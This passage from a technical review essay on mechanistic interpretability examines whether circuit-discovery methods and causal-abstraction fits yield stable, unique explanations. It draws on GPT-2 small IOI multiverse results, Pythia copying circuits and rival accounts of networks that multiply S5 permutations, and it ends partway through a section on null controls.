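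The area describes a family of circuits, so an analyst still has to choose one to explain or combine circuits from many thresholds. Which method is better can also depend on where the search stops. At 80% faithfulness, A needs 10% of the edges and B needs 34%. At 95%, A needs 75% and B needs 46%, so an analyst using that threshold would get a smaller circuit from B, even though it scored worse on area.

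Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks rewarding small, accurate circuits rest on the assumption that compression leads towards a single essential core. The area score doesn't depend on this assumption, because a method can score well even if a dozen other circuits of each size would work equally well. Analysts make the assumption when they present the winning method's smallest circuit as the model's mechanism.

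## Whether different choices yield different explanations

Most experiments so far change one analytic choice and compare the resulting edges or scores. But an analyst makes all the choices together, and readers care more about the analyst's conclusions than the list of edges. Testing whether defensible choices lead to different conclusions requires varying all the choices at once.

Psychologists already have a way to test whether a result depends on the analyst's choices. In 2016, Steegen, Gelman and two co-authors proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the specification curve, a chart that sorts these combinations by their results and marks underneath which choices each one used. Readers can then see how many combinations support a finding and whether the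 exceptions have a choice in common.

### A multiverse for one circuit

In August 2026, Mahale published a multiverse analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small. He preregistered the plan and decision rules before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome so that he could not present either one as a surprise.

His grid crossed seven choices: the objective the search uses to score edges, the ablation type, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold a circuit has to reach, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. One of the seven objectives crashed in the software he used, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that reached the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim.

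A "claim" in this study is a statement that a provider might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into such a statement. The main version gives only the band of layers that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). It does not mention name movers or the rule of discarding the repeated name. Whether two analysts file the same claim therefore does not show whether they agree on the algorithm.

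He measured disagreement as the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give claim $c$. If six of ten specifications give one claim and the other four give another, $F = 1 - (30 + 12)/90 \approx 0.53$, so about half of all pairs of specifications give different claims.

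In the real grid, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The maximum for nine possible claims is about 89%. The claims were distributed as follows:

| Layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Mahale proposes that a claim be filed only if at least 80% of specifications give it, or 90% or 95% under a stricter standard. The most common claim reached 41.1%. Coarser claims did better but still failed. When he kept the layers but not the size, 57.3% of pairs disagreed. His coarsest claim was about which part of the input mattered most. It had only two possible versions, yet 39.5% of pairs disagreed on it.

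Agreeing on one choice in advance would not have solved the problem:

| Choice that all analysts make alike | Settings in the grid | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric affects the claims most, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompts accounted for 79%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the ablation and leave most of the disagreement about claims in place.

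### How much of the disagreement is about size

The threshold rule determined circuit size, and most accepted circuits were either very small or very large. Mahale calls this a general hazard for multiverse analysis and reports his results separately for each size. He also drew random circuits of the same sizes for comparison.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Pairs that disagree | Random pairs that disagree |
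|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two most common claims, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", is between very large circuits and small ones. The 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges all led to the same claim, which, given the counts, can only be "early layers, distributed". Among the remaining circuits, 68% led to claims about late layers and 19% to claims about early ones. Mahale treats the two claims as contradictory, but a small late-layer circuit could lie entirely inside a circuit with 10,000 edges, which contains nearly a third of the model.

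Differences in circuit size also explain the study's median Jaccard overlap of only 4%. A 10-edge circuit contained entirely in a 500-edge circuit has an overlap of 2%. The sizes in the table imply that about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, and such pairs cannot overlap by more than 4% whichever edges they contain. Even if every smaller circuit had been part of every larger one, the median would have been only 5%. Better evidence of real structural disagreement is that only 1% of all pairs overlapped by more than 80%, although about a fifth have equal sizes and could have overlapped completely.

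To remove the influence of size, Mahale reduced the claim to the layer band alone and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The claims differed in 27.1% of pairs, still above the 20% threshold for instability he had set in advance. When the claim also included size, it differed in 27.5% of pairs of equal-sized circuits.

The largest circuits never disagreed, which pulls this average down. About 87% of the disagreements behind the 27.5% come from pairs of 10-edge circuits, whose accuracy was about 51%, no better than guessing. Even without those circuits, disagreement was common. Among circuits with 20 to 2,000 edges, equal-sized pairs disagreed about 46% of the time.

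The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Over all specifications, claims from the real circuits were less stable than claims from random ones, which disagreed on 67.7% of pairs. With size held fixed, claims from the real circuits were more stable, disagreeing on 27.5% of pairs against 42.3% for random ones. Mahale takes this as evidence that discovered circuits carry information about the model, which seems right for circuits with up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more stable, but only because that many random edges reach nearly every component and therefore nearly always produce the same claim.

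The study is also limited because it has one author, covers one model and one task, and over half the specifications dropped out. Circuits accepted using comprehensiveness, by far the easiest metric to satisfy, made up 52% of all accepted circuits instead of the planned 25%. This may be why so many accepted circuits could not do the task, since removing ten important edges can damage a model even if those edges achieve nothing on their own.

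All the searches also scored edges by gradients and came from one software library, which did not offer Li and Janson's optimal ablation, for example. Mahale concludes that 73.2% is a lower bound for the full range of defensible choices, but this doesn't follow, because the missing specifications might have agreed with the majority. He had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, with criteria for success, but had not run it when he wrote the paper.

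### Seven settings of one search

Méloux and colleagues made a smaller comparison, of edges instead of claims and between circuits of more similar size. They applied seven settings of the gradient-based search to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying how the search estimates an edge's score, how it combines the scores over prompts and what replaces the removed edges. They measured each circuit's overlap with a median circuit computed from all seven.

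On the date-range task, an analyst could not have chosen among six of the seven circuits by their error, which was 19% or 20% for each. One of the six, with 28 edges, matched the median circuit. The overlaps of the other five with it ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The lowest came from a setting that took the median of each edge's scores over the prompts instead of their sum and used corrupted prompts instead of a mean. Only three of that circuit's ten edges were in the median circuit. Another search, which followed the gradients through the activations instead of the inputs, found 17 edges, four of them in the median circuit.

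On the other two tasks, every circuit gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it matters little how much the circuits overlap. The subject-verb circuits overlapped by at least 0.53, but this doesn't mean the analysts agreed on an explanation, because those circuits usually failed to reproduce the model's answers.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability, which more prompts or better estimators might reduce, from non-identifiability, in which more than one explanation would fit even with unlimited data. We would expect non-identifiability to produce equal errors with different edges, but results from seven settings can't establish it.

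### When different circuits do the same work

Circuits with different edges can have the same explanation. If two heads both copy the name, one search may keep the first head and another may keep the second, and the analyst would describe the same algorithm in both cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that much of the variation between circuits is of this kind.

They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D … A B C, and has to predict D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four as a control. They kept the search method and threshold fixed for each model and extracted three circuits per condition. Across five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

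In Pythia-1.4B, nearly all the variation between circuits was unrelated to word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and three searches within a single band had an average overlap of only 0.39. Because the overlap between bands was low and circuits for rarer words were larger, someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have reported that the model handles them separately.

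Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits did anything special for that band. They began with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

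Transfer efficiency is near 100% when the edges help with all words alike and near 0% when they help only with their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and edges shared by most of the conditions could replace them with almost no loss.

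A test that cannot detect specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers built a case where they knew it existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table of word pairs. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, the two rules used different parts of the model, since removing the later attention heads damaged only the copying and removing the later MLP blocks damaged only the use of the memorised table.

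The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a slightly negative transfer efficiency (−0.06). The method can therefore detect distinct mechanisms, at least when they are as cleanly separated as these.

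The second task, subject-verb agreement, gave a similar result in another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% where word length could be matched.

The copying circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which would mean the smaller circuits lack something the larger ones have. The transfer test could also miss a difference between two frequency bands that use the same edge at different token positions, because their circuits keep or drop an edge at all positions together.

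A further experiment did not depend on circuits. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the final position between a run with words from one band and a run with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in run at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The researchers interpret this as causal evidence that the internal representations are interchangeable. However, the swaps worked best in the last few layers, where the model has probably already computed the answer. The swaps therefore show that the model encodes its answers similarly for rare and common words, but they don't show that it computes those answers in the same way.

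### Whether kappa answers the objection

Mahale anticipates the objection that his circuits are versions of one mechanism. He argues that if they were, they would get the same prompts right and wrong, but their agreement is close to chance (a kappa of 0.015).

Kappa is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. A third of his circuits have 10 edges and perform at chance, which pulls kappa towards zero. Circuits that perform this badly are not evidence that the model has several mechanisms.

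His stronger evidence is the low kappa among circuits that are about 95% accurate. But when errors are this rare, kappa depends on very few prompts. If two circuits were each wrong on 5 of 100 prompts and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 90.5 prompts.

| Errors in common | Prompts on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.37 |

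An average over thousands of pairs is more stable than any one of these values, so the errors in Mahale's accurate circuits may well be unrelated. But two circuits could share the mechanism that gets 95 prompts right and lack different minor edges. Kappa would then be close to zero despite the shared mechanism, because the missing edges would determine which prompts each circuit gets wrong.

The kappa calculation may also be flawed, because the seeds and prompt variants in the grid changed the prompts, and Mahale does not say whether he scored every circuit on the same set. If some comparisons paired answers to different prompts, they would push kappa towards zero regardless of what the circuits compute.

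The copying circuits might not pass his test either. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, which they count as evidence of equivalence. But the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on their own bands, and at those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. Kappa could therefore be near zero here too, so the evidence for one mechanism has to come from the transfer tests.

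Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the specification fixed, while Mahale changed the specification, so neither study settles what the other tested. A better test of Mahale's circuits would exclude those that cannot do the task and compare the logit differences of the others prompt by prompt. Logit differences measure how strongly a circuit favors one name over another, so they can reveal differences between two circuits even on prompts that both get right.

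### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

In both of these studies, the circuits differed as a by-product of other choices. Chen and colleagues instead looked for different circuits on purpose. Their search, like Edge Pruning, trains an adjustable weight for every edge in GPT-2 small. It minimises

$$\text{loss} = T + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 R + \lambda_3 O$$

Here $T$ is lower when the circuit does the task better, $S$ grows with the number of edges, and $R$ is lower if the rest of the model can't do the task once the circuit is removed. Chen and colleagues added $O$, which penalises edges already in an earlier circuit. The $\lambda$ values weight the last three terms.

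For IOI, one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289 both ranked the right name first on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of about 2%. Pairs of circuits for other grammar tasks and for docstrings overlapped by between 5% and 11%, with accuracies of at least 91%.

Repeating the IOI search 20 times gave circuits averaging about 930 edges. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but all 20 shared only the 11 that led to the three-edge circuit. Without the overlap penalty, when only the random starting point differed, the 20 circuits shared 20 of 6,560 edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, and that each circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

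The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Twenty random circuits of the same size would use about 14,300 different edges, nearly twice as many, and would almost certainly have none in common. The searches therefore return to the same region of the model even when penalized for doing so. More importantly, the 11 common edges can do most of the task on their own, so circuits can differ in 99% of their edges and still depend on the same few for most of their success. Jaccard overlap doesn't show this because it counts every edge equally.

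### Found in the model or made by the search

Chen and colleagues go further and say that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. Their evidence is that each circuit does the task when all other edges are set to zero. This shows what a circuit's edges can do alone, but not what they do in a normal run.

One of their results counts against the stronger claim. When they removed the first IOI circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to use it to do the task. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the second circuit works only when nearly all other edges are switched off. The search may have encouraged the drop in accuracy, since its third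 term rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model.

A trained search could also create a function that the model does not normally use. It adjusts over 32,000 switches and is rewarded whenever the remaining edges put the right name first. Zero ablation may make this easier, because it moves the network far from its usual states. Choosing which parts to keep can by itself make even a network with random weights perform a task, so a successful search does not prove that training put the mechanism there. Running the same search on GPT-2 small with randomised weights would show how much the search can achieve without anything the model learned, but the main experiments did not include this control.

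Results from other search methods suggest that circuits overlap less when the search has more freedom. ACDC, which trains no weights, found IOI circuits that shared about half their edges when it used resampled activations. Edge Pruning, which does train weights, found much less similar circuits when its only target was the right answer. This pattern would be expected if the search partly constructs the circuits, but also if the model has real redundancy that stricter searches hide. Zero ablation cannot be the whole cause of the low overlap, because Edge Pruning used activations from corrupted prompts.

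### What follows for the explanation

If the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, the analyst's choices have little effect on an explanation of the algorithm. In the usual explanation of copying, some heads mark each word with the one before it, and induction heads use these marks to find the earlier match and copy what came next. In the experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, all five conditions shared 85% to 100% of this mechanism, so an analyst would probably have given the same explanation for any of them.

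An analyst who named the edges that handle rare words, however, would have been wrong, since only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one condition turned up in all three searches. Anyone who plans to monitor or alter particular parts of a model needs the location to be right. Repeating the search and keeping only the edges that recur helps, because 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions turned up in all three searches. This can take a lot of computing time, as finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

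If the model instead has several mechanisms that all operate in normal runs, each circuit may support a true explanation, but none of these explanations is complete. The analyst would have to find out how the mechanisms combine, or which prompts use which mechanism.

If the search created the circuit's function rather than finding one the model uses, an explanation can describe the circuit perfectly and still be false of the model. Agreement between circuits would then be weak evidence for the explanation, because a search that favours small circuits might create the same simple solution every time.

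## How a fitted story can be wrong about the computation

Even if every search returned the same circuit, an analyst would still have to explain what it computes, and a faithfulness score rules out few explanations. Nobody can list every explanation that might fit a language model, but researchers have come close for networks of a few neurons.

### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two input bits. They looked for explanations in two ways.

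The first search began with circuits. The researchers listed every possible subgraph, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that computed XOR without error. Then, layer by layer in each remaining circuit, they listed every logic gate that each neuron's activations could represent.

The second search began with algorithms. The researchers took a formula for XOR, tried assigning its intermediate steps to different groups of neurons, and tested each assignment with interchange interventions. In such a test, the analyst runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the activations of the neurons assigned to a step into a run on another input, the base. The analyst then makes the same substitution in the formula. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base–source pairs for which the network and the formula then give the same output.

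The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search covered only two algorithms. Both reached 100% accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. These are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

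### How one neuron supports two readings

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which shows where the numbers come from. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, but a logic gate outputs 0 or 1, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. One neuron in the first layer allows two:

| Input bits | Activation | Reading with a cut-off of −0.003 | Reading with a cut-off of 0.321 |
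|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron signals "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. An analyst can also read its neighbour either way. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the analyst can assign the two signals to the two neurons in either order and get a consistent story.

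Arguably, both stories miss the obvious explanation, that each neuron roughly counts the 1s in the input. The study could not consider that explanation because it allowed only two-valued features. Some of the variety in the stories therefore comes from limits on the features an analyst can use.

The algorithms are also more similar than they sound. Four of 56 candidate formulas aligned perfectly with the same network. One computes "at least one" and "not both" and requires each to be true, while another computes "both" and "neither" and requires each to be false. These two use the same neurons with the meanings of high and low activation reversed. The remaining two add a redundant step. Few people would call these four formulas rival theories of the network, although Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they differ in algorithm or location.

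The differences in location matter more, because an analyst trying to disable "at least one" must know which neuron to change. But if an explanation only has to predict outputs, it may not matter that many explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view defensible, as long as researchers state what the explanation is for.

It is also unclear how far the counts apply to larger networks. XOR has only four clean inputs, so very little data constrains how each neuron can be interpreted. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, and the count is of circuits, not of their interpretations.

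### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Researchers studying the same kind of network in good faith can also reach rival explanations, as happened in a dispute about a harder task. The task uses permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of items. The 120 permutations of five items form the group $S_5$, where a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. The network receives two permutations and must output their product, the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible input pairs.

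The first account comes from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For example, the matrix for a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is

$$\rho(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

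and multiplying the matrices for 30° and 60° gives the matrix for 90°. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, here $2\cos\theta$, is its character. It is largest for the operation that changes nothing. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works as follows:

1. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it combines the result with the matrix that undoes $c$, and uses the character of $abc^{-1}$ as the score.

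In the rotation example, the correct answer, 90°, scores 2. An answer of 120° leaves a rotation of −30° and scores 1.73, and 180° scores 0.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for $S_5$. The network's output scores correlated with the characters of only two representations, which together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. These were the sign representation, which assigns 1 or −1 depending on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The researchers could also recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ component raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the components for $a$ and $b$ separately had no effect.

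Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets. With four items, the six permutations that leave item 4 in the last place form a subgroup, since performing two of them in a row still leaves it there. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same further permutation gives a coset. If that permutation swaps the first and last places, the coset consists of the six arrangements with item 4 in first place.

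In this story, a neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular coset. Suppose it tests whether the two permutations together move the item in place 1 to place 5. They do so if the place where the first permutation puts the item is the place from which the second permutation fills place 5. The neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value of the first of these places from the value of the second:

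- If the first permutation moves the item to place 3, and the second fills place 5 from place 3, the result is 0 − 0 = 0.
- If the second permutation fills place 5 from place 2 instead, the result is 2 − 0 = 2, and the neuron rules out the move from place 1 to place 5.

The network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the mismatches the first one misses. There are 25 possible pairs of starting and final places, and knowing which pairs hold is enough to identify the permutation.

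### The evidence for each story

Stander and colleagues argued that much of the earlier evidence fitted their coset story equally well. For example, they proved that the number of cosets two permutations share can correlate with the characters. They could not find the matrices in the weights, or any evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Their new evidence included the finding that nearly every neuron's input took almost the same value for all permutations in a coset. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later reported an observation that counts against the coset story, given in the last row below.

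| Observation | Representation story | Coset story |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores correlate with characters | Fits | Fits |
| Removing the weights that the story singles out destroys performance | Fits | Fits |
| Neurons respond almost identically to all members of a coset | Does not predict it | Fits |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar effects on the output | Does not predict it | Fits |
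| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | Does not predict it | Fits |
| Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation | Fits | Does not explain it |

An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. A neuron that merely responded to cosets could mix several irreducible representations, so the coset account does not explain why each neuron uses only one.

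The ablations could not distinguish between the stories because both teams were largely removing the same weights under different descriptions. The recovered matrices show that the hidden layer contains information about the product, but not that the network calculates it by multiplying matrices in the way the representation story says.

Stander and colleagues also tested their coset story by making changes that should either break the network or leave it intact. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%, as they had expected. But when Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a model to which the coset story could not apply, the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests therefore gives the story little support, because a false story would probably have passed too.

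### A third account

Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found that both earlier teams had described its individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues explain this using a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. The corners of an equilateral triangle are a simple example, since rotating or reflecting the triangle onto itself moves each corner to a corner. For four items, the corresponding shape is a tetrahedron, and for five it is a set of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

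The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$. Together they give a candidate answer $z$ to the question $x$ times $y$ the score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\, b'} \left( b \cdot \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \right) \mathrm{ReLU}\left[ a \cdot (b - b') \right]$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. The permutation $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ is what remains of the candidate after undoing $x$ and $y$. If the candidate is right, nothing remains and every corner stays where it is.

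For a triangle, $b \cdot b'$ is 1 if the two corners are the same and −½ if they are different. Pairs of identical corners have a ReLU weight of zero, so they never count against the right answer. A wrong answer moves some corners onto others, and each pair that coincides in this way subtracts its full weight instead of adding half of it. Suppose the values of $a \cdot b$ for corners 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0 and −2. The six possible answers then score as follows:

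| What remains after undoing $x$ and $y$ | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the right answer) | 4 |
| A swap of corners 1 and 2 | 1 |
| A swap of corners 2 and 3 | 1 |
| A swap of corners 1 and 3 | −2 |
| A rotation in either direction | −2 |

The right answer wins although no neuron has multiplied two matrices, and the output is not just a tally of cosets.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than another representation of the same dimension, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The sizes of these sets also correctly rank the remaining representations by how often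 the networks learned them. This agreement is good evidence for the account if, as seems likely, Wu and colleagues did not use those frequencies to construct it.

### Comparing stories by what they can prove

To compare the stories more rigorously, Wu and colleagues asked how much of the network's accuracy each could guarantee. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the story to build an idealised version of the network.
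2. For each question, calculate a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. Calculate a maximum for how far the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the questions on which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the idealised network's margin is 10 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. If the real network could reduce it by 12, the calculation can't guarantee the right answer, although the network may still give it.

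An analyst could also establish the accuracy without any story by running all 14,400 questions. A good story should therefore save time as well as give a high guarantee. The result for 100 networks trained on $S_5$ was:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset story | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' story | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

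The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that 45% of the networks departed from their explanation in identifiable ways. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of corners were missing. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had observed in individual neurons, so either earlier explanation would have seemed to fit them. The third account shows that even combining the two leaves the networks' computation unexplained.

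The paper gives no separate result for the representation story, but reports that neither earlier explanation produced a useful guarantee. The representation story does not specify how the ReLU step multiplies matrices, so it is little help in building an idealised network.

A high guarantee is hard to obtain by choosing a convenient story, because the calculation checks the real weights and the guarantee can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against a story than a high one is in its favor, because translating a verbal account into a calculation involves choices. Wu and colleagues built the calculations for both their own account and the rival coset story, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions for the coset story may have been too pessimistic. It would be useful to see the best guarantee that supporters of the coset story could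 produce.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this dispute, citing the same three studies to argue for stricter standards. They say the first two were partly correct but "incomparable due to their experimental methodology". This is a little misleading, because all three teams used the same task and essentially the same architecture. The first two teams differed mainly in which patterns they looked for in the weights and how they interpreted those patterns. Standardising ablations, metrics and prompts would not remove this kind of disagreement.

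### When the map can be anything

The studies above limited how an analyst could translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues, for instance, used cut-offs on neurons. Interchange interventions are based on causal abstraction, a framework that counts an algorithm as a valid simplification of a network if changing corresponding parts of both has corresponding effects. Without any limit on the translation, these interventions provide almost no evidence for an explanation. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work on this problem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which suggests that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative.

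A simple construction for the four XOR inputs shows how a fitted explanation can be wrong about a network's computation. Suppose an analyst wants to align one layer of a network with an algorithm that has a single intermediate variable.

1. The analyst translates each activation into two labels. When the network runs on the input 01, both labels are "01". The first label determines the value of the variable, and the second stands for everything else.
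2. To perform an interchange with 11 as the source, the analyst replaces the first label, which gives "11, 01".
3. The analyst translates these labels back into an activation and runs the rest of the network.

No normal run produces the labels "11, 01", so the analyst can translate them into any unused activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The analyst can do the same for all 12 pairs in which the base and the source differ. This method does not depend on the algorithm or on training, so an untrained network would also pass.

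The construction requires every input to produce a different activation, since otherwise the labels could not identify the input. The later layers must also be able to produce every output from enough unused activations, and there can be no limit on how complicated the translation is. In the four pairs where the base and source are the same, the interchange changes nothing, so a perfect score also requires the network to do the task. But with 100 inputs, such pairs make up only 1% of the total.

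Testing the translation on new inputs would expose a plain lookup table, which has no entries for them, but not a flexible translation that had learned to do the task itself. In that case, the analyst would be testing an algorithm that the translation carries out, while the network only supplies a distinct code for each input.

Requiring translations to be simple, for example by allowing only directions in activation space, rules out the lookup table but does not guarantee that the story is true. The misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP block was already as simple as a subspace can be. Méloux and colleagues also allowed only simple translations, yet they found several explanations in very small networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate.

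A restriction can also be too tight. If a network stores a variable along a curve, an analyst who allows only straight directions may wrongly conclude that the variable is absent. Someone therefore has to decide how complicated a translation may be, and at present it is usually the analyst who wants the alignment to succeed. If that analyst starts with directions and tries more flexible translations until one works, a fit becomes easy to find again.

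A less arbitrary limit could come from the network. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a variable that an analyst can read with a weighted sum is at least available to that layer. This reason for preferring simple translations does not depend on the result. But later layers can combine those sums in complicated ways, so the analyst would still have to decide how many layers to allow.

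## Controls and commitments that make a fit harder to get

An analyst can estimate how easily a false explanation would pass by running a null control, which applies the same procedure where there is no mechanism to find. If a search finds circuits that pass in a scrambled network about as often as in the trained one, passing is little evidence for an explanation. Commitments made before the results are in also help, by removing some of the analyst's choices.

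### Searching a scrambled network

Conmy and colleagues ran a null control on ACDC and two other search methods, Subnetwork Probing and HISP. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that turns components on or off, while HISP ranks components by gradients and keeps the top ones. The control used the induction task and a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each.

A "reset network" was created by reordering the query, key and value weights of the attention heads and, in models with MLP blocks, the bias terms. This destroys the learned functions but preserves features such as the average size of the activations in each layer. Each search was then run on the reset network and scored by the KL divergence from the original network's output. A close match would mean that the search had produced a behaviour the reset network does not have.

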